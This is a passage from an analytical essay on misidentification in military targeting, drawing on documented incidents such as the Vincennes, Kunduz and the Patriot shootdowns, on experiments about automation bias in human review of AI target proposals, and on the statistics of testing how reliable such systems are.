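| Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | Sites that the New York Times visited | 17% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the type of fighting. In Afghanistan, troops on the ground often fired at people they thought were about to attack them, while the campaign against Islamic State relied heavily on planned strikes on buildings. In those strikes, crews more often failed to notice civilians, which was a factor in 37% of the credible cases at the sites the newspaper visited. The classification is also open to dispute. If analysts wrongly believe only fighters use a building, one researcher might call the result a misidentification and another a failure to detect civilians.

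None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose troops carry out 1,000 attacks, 40 of them harm civilians, and misidentification causes half of those 40. Then 2% of all attacks hit the wrong people. If the same 40 incidents came from only 100 attacks, the figure would be 20%. Lewis's finding would be the same in both cases because it describes only the attacks that harmed civilians.

Friendly fire gives a partial measure of how often people misidentify targets, because an army knows which soldiers are its own. CNA reports that 19 of the 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or 17%, came from friendly fire. That share depends heavily on one mistake near Nasiriyah, where American pilots killed at least ten Marines after being told that no friendly troops were north of a bridge. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was a panel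 marking friendly forces. Their controller told them no friendly forces were nearby, so they decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked a British convoy.

Human error also varies with training and procedure. In the first half of 2005, American troops in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys, often because drivers didn't respond to warnings. Some drivers mistook a green warning laser for a signal to proceed. Casualties fell significantly after the troops changed their tactics. Later changes in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year and didn't appear to make the missions less effective. A machine that outperformed the soldiers of early 2005 might do worse than better-trained soldiers a year later.

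### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airlines and the Iranian military used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's accounts with data from the ship's computers. The data showed that the aircraft climbed steadily, stayed inside a commercial air corridor and sent a civilian identification code. Early on, however, a sailor had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s, which may have come from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Another sailor then began calling out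 falling altitudes. The investigators concluded that he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

During a gun battle, the captain of the USS Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The ship's equipment gave altitude as a number, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. But the captain of a nearby American frigate, who was not in the battle, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of American diplomats' memories, one diplomat recalls that nobody expected a passenger aircraft in that area, although the flight was scheduled.

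### The hospital in Kunduz

In October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship was supporting Afghan and American troops in the Afghan city of Kunduz. Its target was a government building that the Taliban had occupied. It fired instead on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), several hundred metres away. The events in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) show how a wrong location survived several chances to correct it:

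1. The crew took off early without the no-strike list, and a failure of the aircraft's electronics cut off email and video.
2. Believing that someone had fired a missile at them, they moved several miles away, where their sensors were less accurate. The target's coordinates now led them to an empty field.
3. They looked for the nearest large building that fitted the description from the ground, and found the hospital.
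4. When the aircraft returned to its normal position, the same coordinates led to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description.
5. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had access to the no-strike list but did not notice the match.

The firing went on for about half an hour. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), American commanders had received the hospital's coordinates well before the attack, and the charity's officials phoned and emailed frantically to stop it. CENTCOM (2016), the American command for the region, listed fatigue and the pace of operations among the causes.

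The hospital was on the no-strike list, so a program that compared the aim point with the list would very probably have caught this mistake. The case is weaker evidence that machines locate targets better than people, because the aircraft's own equipment first directed the crew to an empty field.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children, as he arrived home in Kabul. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport three days earlier. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly with a white Toyota Corolla. The aid worker drove a white Corolla, and American forces watched him for about eight hours before they fired.

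According to the military's investigation, which Hathaway and Khan quote, analysts thought he was "gingerly loading" a package into the car and saw this as a sign of explosives. They also found it suspicious that he stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and that somebody opened and shut a gate for the car. The coalition had drawn a similar conclusion from a gate at the Razzo family's homes in Mosul six years earlier.

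Watching someone for longer can make this kind of mistake worse. Suppose there was initially a 1% chance that the driver was a bomber, and the analysts then saw him do eight ordinary things. If they treated each as twice as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker, the odds would double eight times, from 1:99 to about 2.6:1, leaving them 72% sure he was a bomber. But if an aid worker was just as likely to do those things, the probability should have stayed at 1%.

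The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed this kind of confirmation bias, poor communication, and errors in carrying out the strike. He also found that a lack of high-resolution video played a role, according to Marguiles (2025) in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) adds that the military did not see children who were outside the drone's video frame. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend developing software that monitors a wider area, which might have detected the children but would not have corrected the belief that the driver was a terrorist.

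### Shooting decisions in the laboratory

Experiments can test time pressure, expectation, fear and fatigue more directly, and the experimenters know the right answers. In a 2001 study by the psychologist Keith Payne, students briefly saw a face and then a picture of a gun or a hand tool. When they had half a second to answer, they mistook roughly a third of the tools for guns, and did so more often after a Black face than after a white one. They made far fewer mistakes when they had more time.

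A 2020 study by the criminologist Paul Taylor shows that how often people mistake a harmless person for a threat can depend heavily on what they have been told to expect. He put 306 American police officers through a simulator in which they answered a call about a possible trespasser. For some of them, the man quickly pulled out a phone. In that group, 62% of the officers who had heard over the radio that he seemed to be holding a gun shot him, compared with 28% of those who had heard nothing about an object and 6% of those who had heard that he was on his phone.

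Fear also makes people shoot too readily. In a 2012 study by Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues, 36 Dutch police officers faced on-screen suspects who either fired a gun or surrendered. In half of the test, a small cannon could fire plastic bullets back at the officers. With the cannon on, the officers shot more surrendering suspects, although they looked at the same parts of the scene as they did with it off. The researchers concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected than on what they saw.

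There is less evidence on how fatigue affects the decision to shoot. In a Norwegian study published in 2001, Rolf Larsen had 44 military cadets attack a camp after several days with almost no sleep. The cadets expected to find dummies, but real people were there, and the instructors had secretly made the cadets' weapons harmless. Fifty-nine percent of the cadets fired. The study cannot separate the effects of fatigue, obedience and expecting dummies.

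These error rates would not apply in a war, because an experimenter can produce almost any rate by changing the time limit or the clarity of the picture, and most real targeting decisions take longer than half a second. The experiments are better evidence of which conditions lead people to make more mistakes. Several of those conditions were present in Kunar and on the Vincennes.

### Arkin's argument

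Ron Arkin, the roboticist who proposed the ethical governor, based his case for autonomous weapons on human failings of this kind. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a robot need not behave perfectly in war, only better than soldiers do. He expected that a robot with no fear of destruction could hold fire until it was surer of its target, and that it would not become angry or seek revenge. He also thought it could avoid scenario fulfilment, which he illustrated with the Vincennes.

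His main evidence about soldiers came from a 2006 survey in which US Army mental health specialists questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10% admitted to hitting or kicking a non-combatant, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated someone.

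The survey supports Arkin's claim that anger leads to abuse. It is weak evidence about targeting, because it did not measure how often soldiers mistook civilians for fighters. A soldier who kicks a detainee has usually not mistaken his identity. Hostile attitudes may make soldiers quicker to see a threat, but the survey did not measure that either.

Deliberate crimes and misidentifications also have different remedies. The American soldiers who murdered hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968 could see that many of their victims were small children, so better recognition would not have saved the villagers. A machine would not have joined in out of rage, but a machine that obeyed every order would have carried out the massacre if its commander had ordered it. In Kunar, Kunduz and Kabul, however, investigators found no intention to kill civilians. CNA says the law reserves the term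 "war crime" for intentional acts or serious negligence. Hathaway and Khan argue that the term can also cover recklessness, and cite several international courts that have accepted this. If a comparison adds soldiers' crimes to their mistakes, a machine could do better overall and still be worse at recognising civilians.

Arkin's point about fear is stronger. The 2013 Joint Staff paper found that misidentification often happened when troops believed they were defending themselves. Lewis and Ilachinski report that troops tended to fire at perceived threats from much further away than self-defence required. A robot at a checkpoint could let a car come closer, and if the car turned out to be a threat, only the robot would be at risk.

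However, people who are in no danger themselves still misidentify targets. Drone crews often sit thousands of miles from the fighting. Common Dreams (2013) reported on a study in which Lewis used classified data from Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. Drones may have had different missions or less experienced crews, so the finding does not prove that distance makes people careless. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear for oneself is the main problem. The people who ordered the Kabul strike feared for the crowd at the airport. A robot protecting that crowd would face the same choice between acting on weak evidence and risking a bombing.

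Arkin acknowledged that machines would not soon be able to tell combatants from civilians in the fog of war, and he limited his proposal to future robots with narrow missions. Until a machine can recognise civilians about as well as a soldier can, its calmness is of limited use because it would still attack the wrong people.

### Doubt and mercy

Critics reply that people also prevent mistakes, because they notice things that nobody told them to look for. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and thought they were planting a bomb. The crew had no need to fire at once, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the diggers were children. At a checkpoint, a car did not stop when a soldier fired a warning flare. The soldier thought haze might have hidden the flare, and fired a second one instead of shooting. The driver saw the second flare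 and stopped.

People may also begin to doubt that a target is military only after an attack has started. In February 2010 a drone crew in the Afghan province of Uruzgan followed two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours, convinced that they carried fighters preparing to attack American troops. Analysts watching the same video had reported children, but this never reached the troops on the ground. The vehicles had been driving away from the American troops and were about 12 kilometres from them when helicopters fired. The pilots stopped when they noticed that the people running away wore bright colours, as Afghan women often do. There were 23 civilian casualties, and there would probably have been more if the pilots had not stopped.

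CNA thinks critics overestimate how well people can tell combatants from civilians. At a United Nations meeting in 2017, someone objected that an autonomous weapon would not recognise a mentally ill person who only seemed to be a combatant. CNA replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan had killed several people who appeared threatening and turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. In another Afghan case, American snipers shot a farmer who climbed out of a ditch with something in his hand. The Afghan police with them recognised him only after he was dead.

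Mercy is separate from accuracy. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man no longer seemed like an enemy. The soldier was a lawful target, so a machine that fired would have identified him correctly. Mercy can also save people whom soldiers have orders to kill. At My Lai, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the villagers and the troops and helped fly some of the villagers out.

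Statistics on civilian casualties leave out most cases in which a soldier correctly spares a civilian. Lewis's data may include a soldier who wrongly kills a farmer, but will seldom include one who hesitates and spares him. The data are therefore better evidence of how human judgement fails than of how often it works.

### Why the error rate is unknown

To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know who was actually attacked in a large sample of strikes, and militaries rarely find out. Among the more than 1,300 assessments from Iraq and Syria, Hathaway and Khan found one case in which officials visited the strike site and another in which they interviewed survivors or witnesses. Fewer than 12% of the cases the military accepted as credible led to a full investigation.

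Most assessments ended before anyone looked for video of the strike. More than half of the rejected reports failed because officials found no record of a strike in the area, but the records were unreliable. One officer warned that the strike log was inaccurate and should not be used to identify strikes. When officials did review video, it was often their main evidence, although the military had recorded it to check whether the strike hit its target. The footage often lasted only seconds or minutes and could not show people under roofs or rubble. At the sites the New York Times visited, there were nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the coalition had acknowledged.

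An attack can also seem to confirm a mistaken belief. In November 2016, a task force looking for an explosives factory near Raqqa in Syria saw white bags in a compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck leaving the compound and thought it saw a second explosion, which suggested that the truck carried explosives, so it bombed three buildings. Reviewers later found that the apparent second explosion was only the effects of the first reflecting off a nearby building, and concluded that the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

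According to PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, the coalition officially counted 1,139 civilians killed in 31,406 air strikes, or one for every 28 strikes. Khan and Anand Gopal examined 103 strikes in three areas of northern Iraq for *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine article. Their sample included strikes that nobody had reported as harming civilians. One in five of the 103 strikes had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, the reporters could find no Islamic State target nearby.

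Those figures imply that roughly one strike in ten killed civilians where there was no apparent target, which is probably the closest published estimate of a human error rate. It comes from a small sample in one campaign, and journalists who arrive months later can miss signs of a target that has since moved. It also leaves out strikes that hit the wrong building while it was empty. The coalition's own records could not provide a reliable rate, because a civilian a crew mistook for a fighter may stay recorded as an enemy killed unless someone reports the mistake and investigators accept the report.

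## Does it help to have a person approve each strike?

Software can propose targets, and an officer can approve or reject each one. Many critics who think a person would do better than a machine would require at least this approval, and some defenders of machine targeting also prefer it to a machine acting alone. But approval makes the list of targets more accurate only if the officer is more likely to reject a wrong proposal than a right one, and experiments have had mixed results on how well people do that.

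### The arithmetic of two checks

If a machine has wrongly flagged a civilian, the civilian is still in danger only if the reviewer makes the same mistake:

chance that both err = chance that the machine errs × chance that the person errs when the machine has

Suppose the machine wrongly flags 5% of civilians as combatants. If a reviewer rejects 80% of these flags, 1% of civilians (5% × 20%) are still approved as targets. If the reviewer usually defers to the machine and rejects only 30%, the figure is 3.5% (5% × 70%).

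A reviewer can miss more of the machine's mistakes than their own error rate suggests. If the machine and the reviewer each misidentify 5% of civilians when working alone, the combined rate is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, only if their mistakes are independent. But a hoe that looks like a rifle to the machine often looks like one to a person too.

Reviewers also reject some legitimate targets. In the earlier example of 500 fighters among 10,000 people, the basic classifier flagged 475 fighters and 475 civilians. The table shows what different reviewers would do with that list.

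| Reviewer | Civilians rejected | Fighters rejected | Civilians approved | Fighters approved | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 95 | about 428 | 82% |
| Deferential | 30% | 3% | about 333 | about 461 | 58% |
| Rejects at random | 80% | 80% | 95 | 95 | 50% |

The random reviewer spares as many civilians as the careful one, but only by approving far fewer strikes, and half the people on the final list are still civilians. A high rejection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a review works.

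A reviewer cannot correct an error in data that both the reviewer and the machine rely on. Suppose 200 of the 475 wrongly flagged civilians are on the list because of an error in the phone records, and the reviewer checks the same records. A careful reviewer might still reject 80% of the other 275, leaving 55, but would approve all 200 with faulty records. The reviewer would then approve 255 civilians, or 2.7%, instead of 95. Reviewers who see only the machine's proposals also cannot find the fighters it missed.

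### Following bad advice

The tendency to accept a machine's output even against one's own evidence is called automation bias. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, looked for excessive trust of this kind in 558 people, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online. Each participant controlled an imaginary armed drone for 12 rounds, which all followed the same steps:

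1. Eight grey photographs appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies.
2. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant tried to remember which symbol it had carried.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer.
4. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The robot's advice was random. Participants did not know this, although the robot had said when it introduced itself that it could make mistakes. They never learned which answers were right. Before the test, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike.

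When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. UC Merced's summary of the research, *Study* (2024), reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. In the paper, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, but the lower figures cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. The robot disagreed in about half of the rounds, and participants almost never changed their answers in the others, so accuracy over the whole test probably fell about half as far.

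The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed 68% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65% when a plain machine disagreed by text. They switched from "enemy" to "ally" more readily than the reverse, so the bad advice was more likely to make them spare enemies than kill civilians.

Holbrook and colleagues' task was a memory test, and they did not intend it to model how militaries identify targets. Once the symbol had gone, participants had nothing left to check. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. It is reasonable to follow a more capable partner when unsure, but participants wrongly assumed that the robot was capable, and without feedback they had no good way to find out. Officers who seldom learn whether earlier strikes hit the right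 people have the same problem.

### Ignoring the labels

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, found that machine advice had almost no effect. Officer cadets watched video clips lasting about 20 seconds and played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip a person appeared and produced either a rifle or a camera in one set, and either a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets had to shoot if the person was armed and otherwise hold fire. A third of the 24 clips had a correct label like those vision software produces, a third had a wrong label, and a third had none.

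The first round, in August 2024, had 54 participants. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers, based at UNSW Canberra, suspected that the footage was so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 cadets in September. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Footage | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
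| Clear | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Blurred | 69% | 67% | 72% |

The labels again had no significant effect, although cadets who saw the blurred clips were more likely to say that labels had influenced them. The samples were small, and by a rough calculation the study could easily have missed a difference of 8 percentage points in clear footage or 12 in blurred footage.

The cadets were sometimes wrong to trust their own eyes. When a person in military clothing held an oddly shaped camera and the label was wrong, the researchers' statistical model put the chance of a correct decision at 32% in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. This means most cadets would have shot someone holding a camera. The researchers also describe the cadets as hesitant to shoot, which is hard to reconcile with these estimates. Correct labels had no significant effect either, although they might have helped the cadets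 avoid some of these mistakes.

Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, which was sensible because half of the labels were wrong. The study is good evidence that people can ignore unreliable advice when they can see the scene for themselves, but it cannot show whether they would make good use of reliable advice.

### Skill and stated reliability

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

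Participants changed 23% of their answers, more often when the images were harder. This rate looks much lower than those Holbrook and colleagues found, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it would have contradicted participants about half of the time. If they seldom changed their answers when the adviser agreed, they changed them in nearly half of the rounds when it disagreed.

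People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to be impressed by a technology but not to recognise its limits.

In May 2025, cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 of them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. The paper's tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, but the ratios are similar.

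Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested. The stated level of testing hardly affected the civilians. Whether the adviser was human made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people match their trust to a system's reliability, but say they cannot prove this.

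The difference may have more to do with skill at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds with no time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than chance. A person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so many of the civilians' changes may not have been due to bias. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

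### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how much people could see, how quickly they had to decide, what they knew about the task and whether they could learn from mistakes.

| Study | Who decided | What they saw | Feedback | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | University and online participants | Photographs shown for 0.65 seconds, with the crucial symbol then removed | None | Changed 58–67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
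| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Australian officer cadets | A 20-second clip of the whole scene | Many wrong labels were visibly wrong | No significant effect |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | Partly hidden aircraft, for 7 or 10 seconds | In practice rounds only | Changed 23% of answers |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | The same aircraft | In practice rounds only | Changed 14% or 6.5% of answers |

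People mostly relied on the machine when their own evidence was poor. Holbrook's participants could not look again at the missing symbol, whereas the Australian cadets could watch a person raise a rifle. An officer looking at a farmer from several kilometres away is probably somewhere between these cases. The officer has more time than any of the participants did, but that won't help if the image is too coarse to show what the farmer is holding.

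In all of these experiments, the advice was right only about half the time. A military would be unlikely to field a system that inaccurate. Reviewers of a real system would have to find occasional mistakes among many correct proposals, and seeing mostly correct proposals can make them less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

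Better software may therefore reduce mistaken approvals by less than it reduces the machine's own mistakes. Suppose engineers cut the share of civilians whom the machine wrongly flags from 5% to 1%, but reviewers come to trust it and reject only 30% of its mistakes instead of 80%. The share of civilians approved as targets would fall only from 1% to 0.7%.

In a broader comparison in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI tended to improve results when people were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make its results worse.

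If this pattern holds in war, the value of human approval depends on the target. People may well be better than current machines at judging whether a villager is taking part in hostilities, so a person and a machine together could outperform either alone. A reviewer might mostly add errors when the task is recognising a radar by its signal. But most of the pooled experiments did not involve military tasks, and many counted every kind of error equally. By that measure, a reviewer who wrongly rejects strikes on ten fighters and saves five civilians has made the system less accurate, yet many people would consider that a good result.

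The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes, whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner even though the ship's equipment had correct data about it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, the air defence system that failed at Dhahran in 1991, has two modes for firing its interceptors. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

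Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operates lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot since the 1970s, advised the Army in 1992 to be cautious with this mode. But the Army had just used it against Iraqi Scuds and was very pleased with the results, and it went on to reduce the crews' experience and training.

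In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have threatened the battery's crew. The signal that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had failed. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the Patriot's crew had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators thought the crew had followed existing procedures.

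Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Scharre says the battery was in semi-autonomous mode and that an operator accepted the wrong classification. MIT Technology Review, reporting on a review by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, describes the protocol as largely automatic. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) adds that the crew apparently lacked equipment that might have prevented the mistake.

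Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that someone would double-check before any launch. On 2 April interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer coordinating the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode, in which a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. Hawley says the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed its pilot.

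The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. Having people at three sites did little to prevent the mistake, presumably because they all relied on the same false information.

The Patriot fired on 11 targets in that war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called this 18% rate unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, and Scharre quotes the Defense Science Board's estimate that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The batteries correctly held fire on nearly all of these aircraft, but the base rate of enemy missiles was so low that two mistakes made up almost a fifth of the engagements.

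Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the Army's inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising drills over critical thinking. Crews learned the steps for operating the system but not how to judge whether it was wrong. Hawley believes that a highly automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

Hawley also doubts that training can solve the whole problem, because people are bad at watching a machine when they almost never have to intervene. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications. When Hawley wrote, similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially in situations the operators had not trained for.

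The Patriot crews had to decide within about a minute and believed that a missile might be coming towards them. An officer who reviews a proposed strike on a house may have hours and be in no danger. The Patriot incidents are therefore strong evidence that formal human control can fail, but we can't infer much from them about how often a slower review would fail.

### Stopping the second mistake

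Scharre draws a different lesson from the Patriot, which is that even a person who is no better than the machine at recognising targets can limit the damage after a failure. People failed to prevent either shootdown, but they soon realised what had happened and stopped the batteries from firing on more friendly aircraft. A fully autonomous Patriot might have repeated the mistake that destroyed the Tornado whenever the same conditions recurred.

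Human intervention matters more for machines than for soldiers because identical machines share their faults. Suppose a fault makes each of 50 drones attack one civilian lorry an hour. They will destroy 500 lorries if nobody can intervene for ten hours, but only 50 if someone recognises the problem and recalls them after an hour. If a person must approve each strike, reviewers might approve the first few and then reject the rest once they hear what the drones hit. Soldiers with the same faulty briefing can also repeat a mistake, but they are more likely to notice that something is wrong and tell each other.

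A person on the loop can also limit the damage if the system works slowly enough for them to react. The argument therefore supports having an effective way to stop a weapon more directly than it supports having a person approve every strike.

The safeguard also depends on someone discovering the first mistake. An air force notices quickly when one of its aircraft does not return. When a strike kills civilians, the military may never find out, as the assessments from Iraq and Syria showed. If the drones' operators record each burning lorry as a destroyed military vehicle, they will have no reason to recall them. A person is therefore a better safeguard against repeated attacks on friendly forces than against those on civilians.

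### When approval adds reliability

A review is most useful when the reviewer has information that the machine did not use. In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, two American airmen guided a missile towards the supposed coordinates of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the missile's camera became clearer, and they saw what looked like a church steeple. They steered the missile into an empty field with about three seconds to spare. With only the coordinates and the label "radar", they would have had no reason to doubt the target.

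General knowledge can serve the same purpose. Scharre recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. But people tell this story because Petrov was right, so it doesn't show how often officers in his position would be right.

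Asking for a reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's answer can make that judgement more independent. This is not enough on its own, since Holbrook's participants answered first and still changed their minds most of the time when the robot disagreed. Letting the reviewer also look at a second source, such as video from another angle, would probably help more.

Checking a second source takes time. An officer who receives 20 proposals in an eight-hour shift can spend 24 minutes on each, but one who receives 400 has 72 seconds. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to review each target proposed by the Lavender system in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong.

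Scharre's model for combining people and machines is a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as a team. He observed in 2016 that when the team had only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected that people would need more time per move to contribute as computers improved.

Some military researchers think people should not try to approve every action. Hepworth and colleagues argue that such close control becomes micromanagement once one person directs many capable robots. They would rather have commanders set a mission's purpose and limits and let the machines act within them, as officers already do with subordinates. This would avoid rushed approvals, but it would also remove the human check on each target. A machine that misidentified a target would go on to attack it if the strike fell within the commander's limits.

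Reviewers also need real authority to refuse. If an officer must justify each rejection in writing but can approve with one click, approval becomes the easy choice. The default also matters, since a Patriot in automatic mode fired unless somebody intervened. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly because they will feel less guilty if it is wrong. An officer may think the software has already made the decision, while the engineers who built it assume the officer will make it.

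Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn when the machine is reliable. Hawley recommends that crews build trust gradually through experience and train on difficult cases in which the system is wrong. These cases should not make the machine look worse than it is, or reviewers may ignore it even when it is right, as the Australian cadets did.

A military could measure its reviewers in the same way, by mixing known mistakes into the proposals and counting how many the reviewers reject. This would replace the assumed 80% or 30% with a measured rate. The planted mistakes would have to be as hard to recognise as the machine's real ones, and staff would have to stop any approved ones from reaching a weapon.

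## Can testing show that such a system is reliable enough?

A military can test a targeting system before using it by showing it people whose status the testers know and counting its mistakes. Testers can use simple statistics to calculate how many people the test needs, and the number is manageable for an error rate such as one in 1,000. But the result applies to a war only if the test conditions resemble those of the war, and often they won't.

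### How much a clean run proves

If a system tested on 100 civilians flags none of them, it may be perfect, but a system that wrongly flags 1% of civilians would also flag none about 37% of the time.

To find which error rates a clean run does rule out, let p be the chance that the system wrongly flags a civilian and n the number of civilians in the test. If the trials are independent, the chance of no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

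(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a system wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. For example, 60 operations without a complication rule out only complication rates above about 5%.

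If the system makes mistakes during the test, it can still meet the standard, but the test has to be longer.

| Mistakes in the test | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

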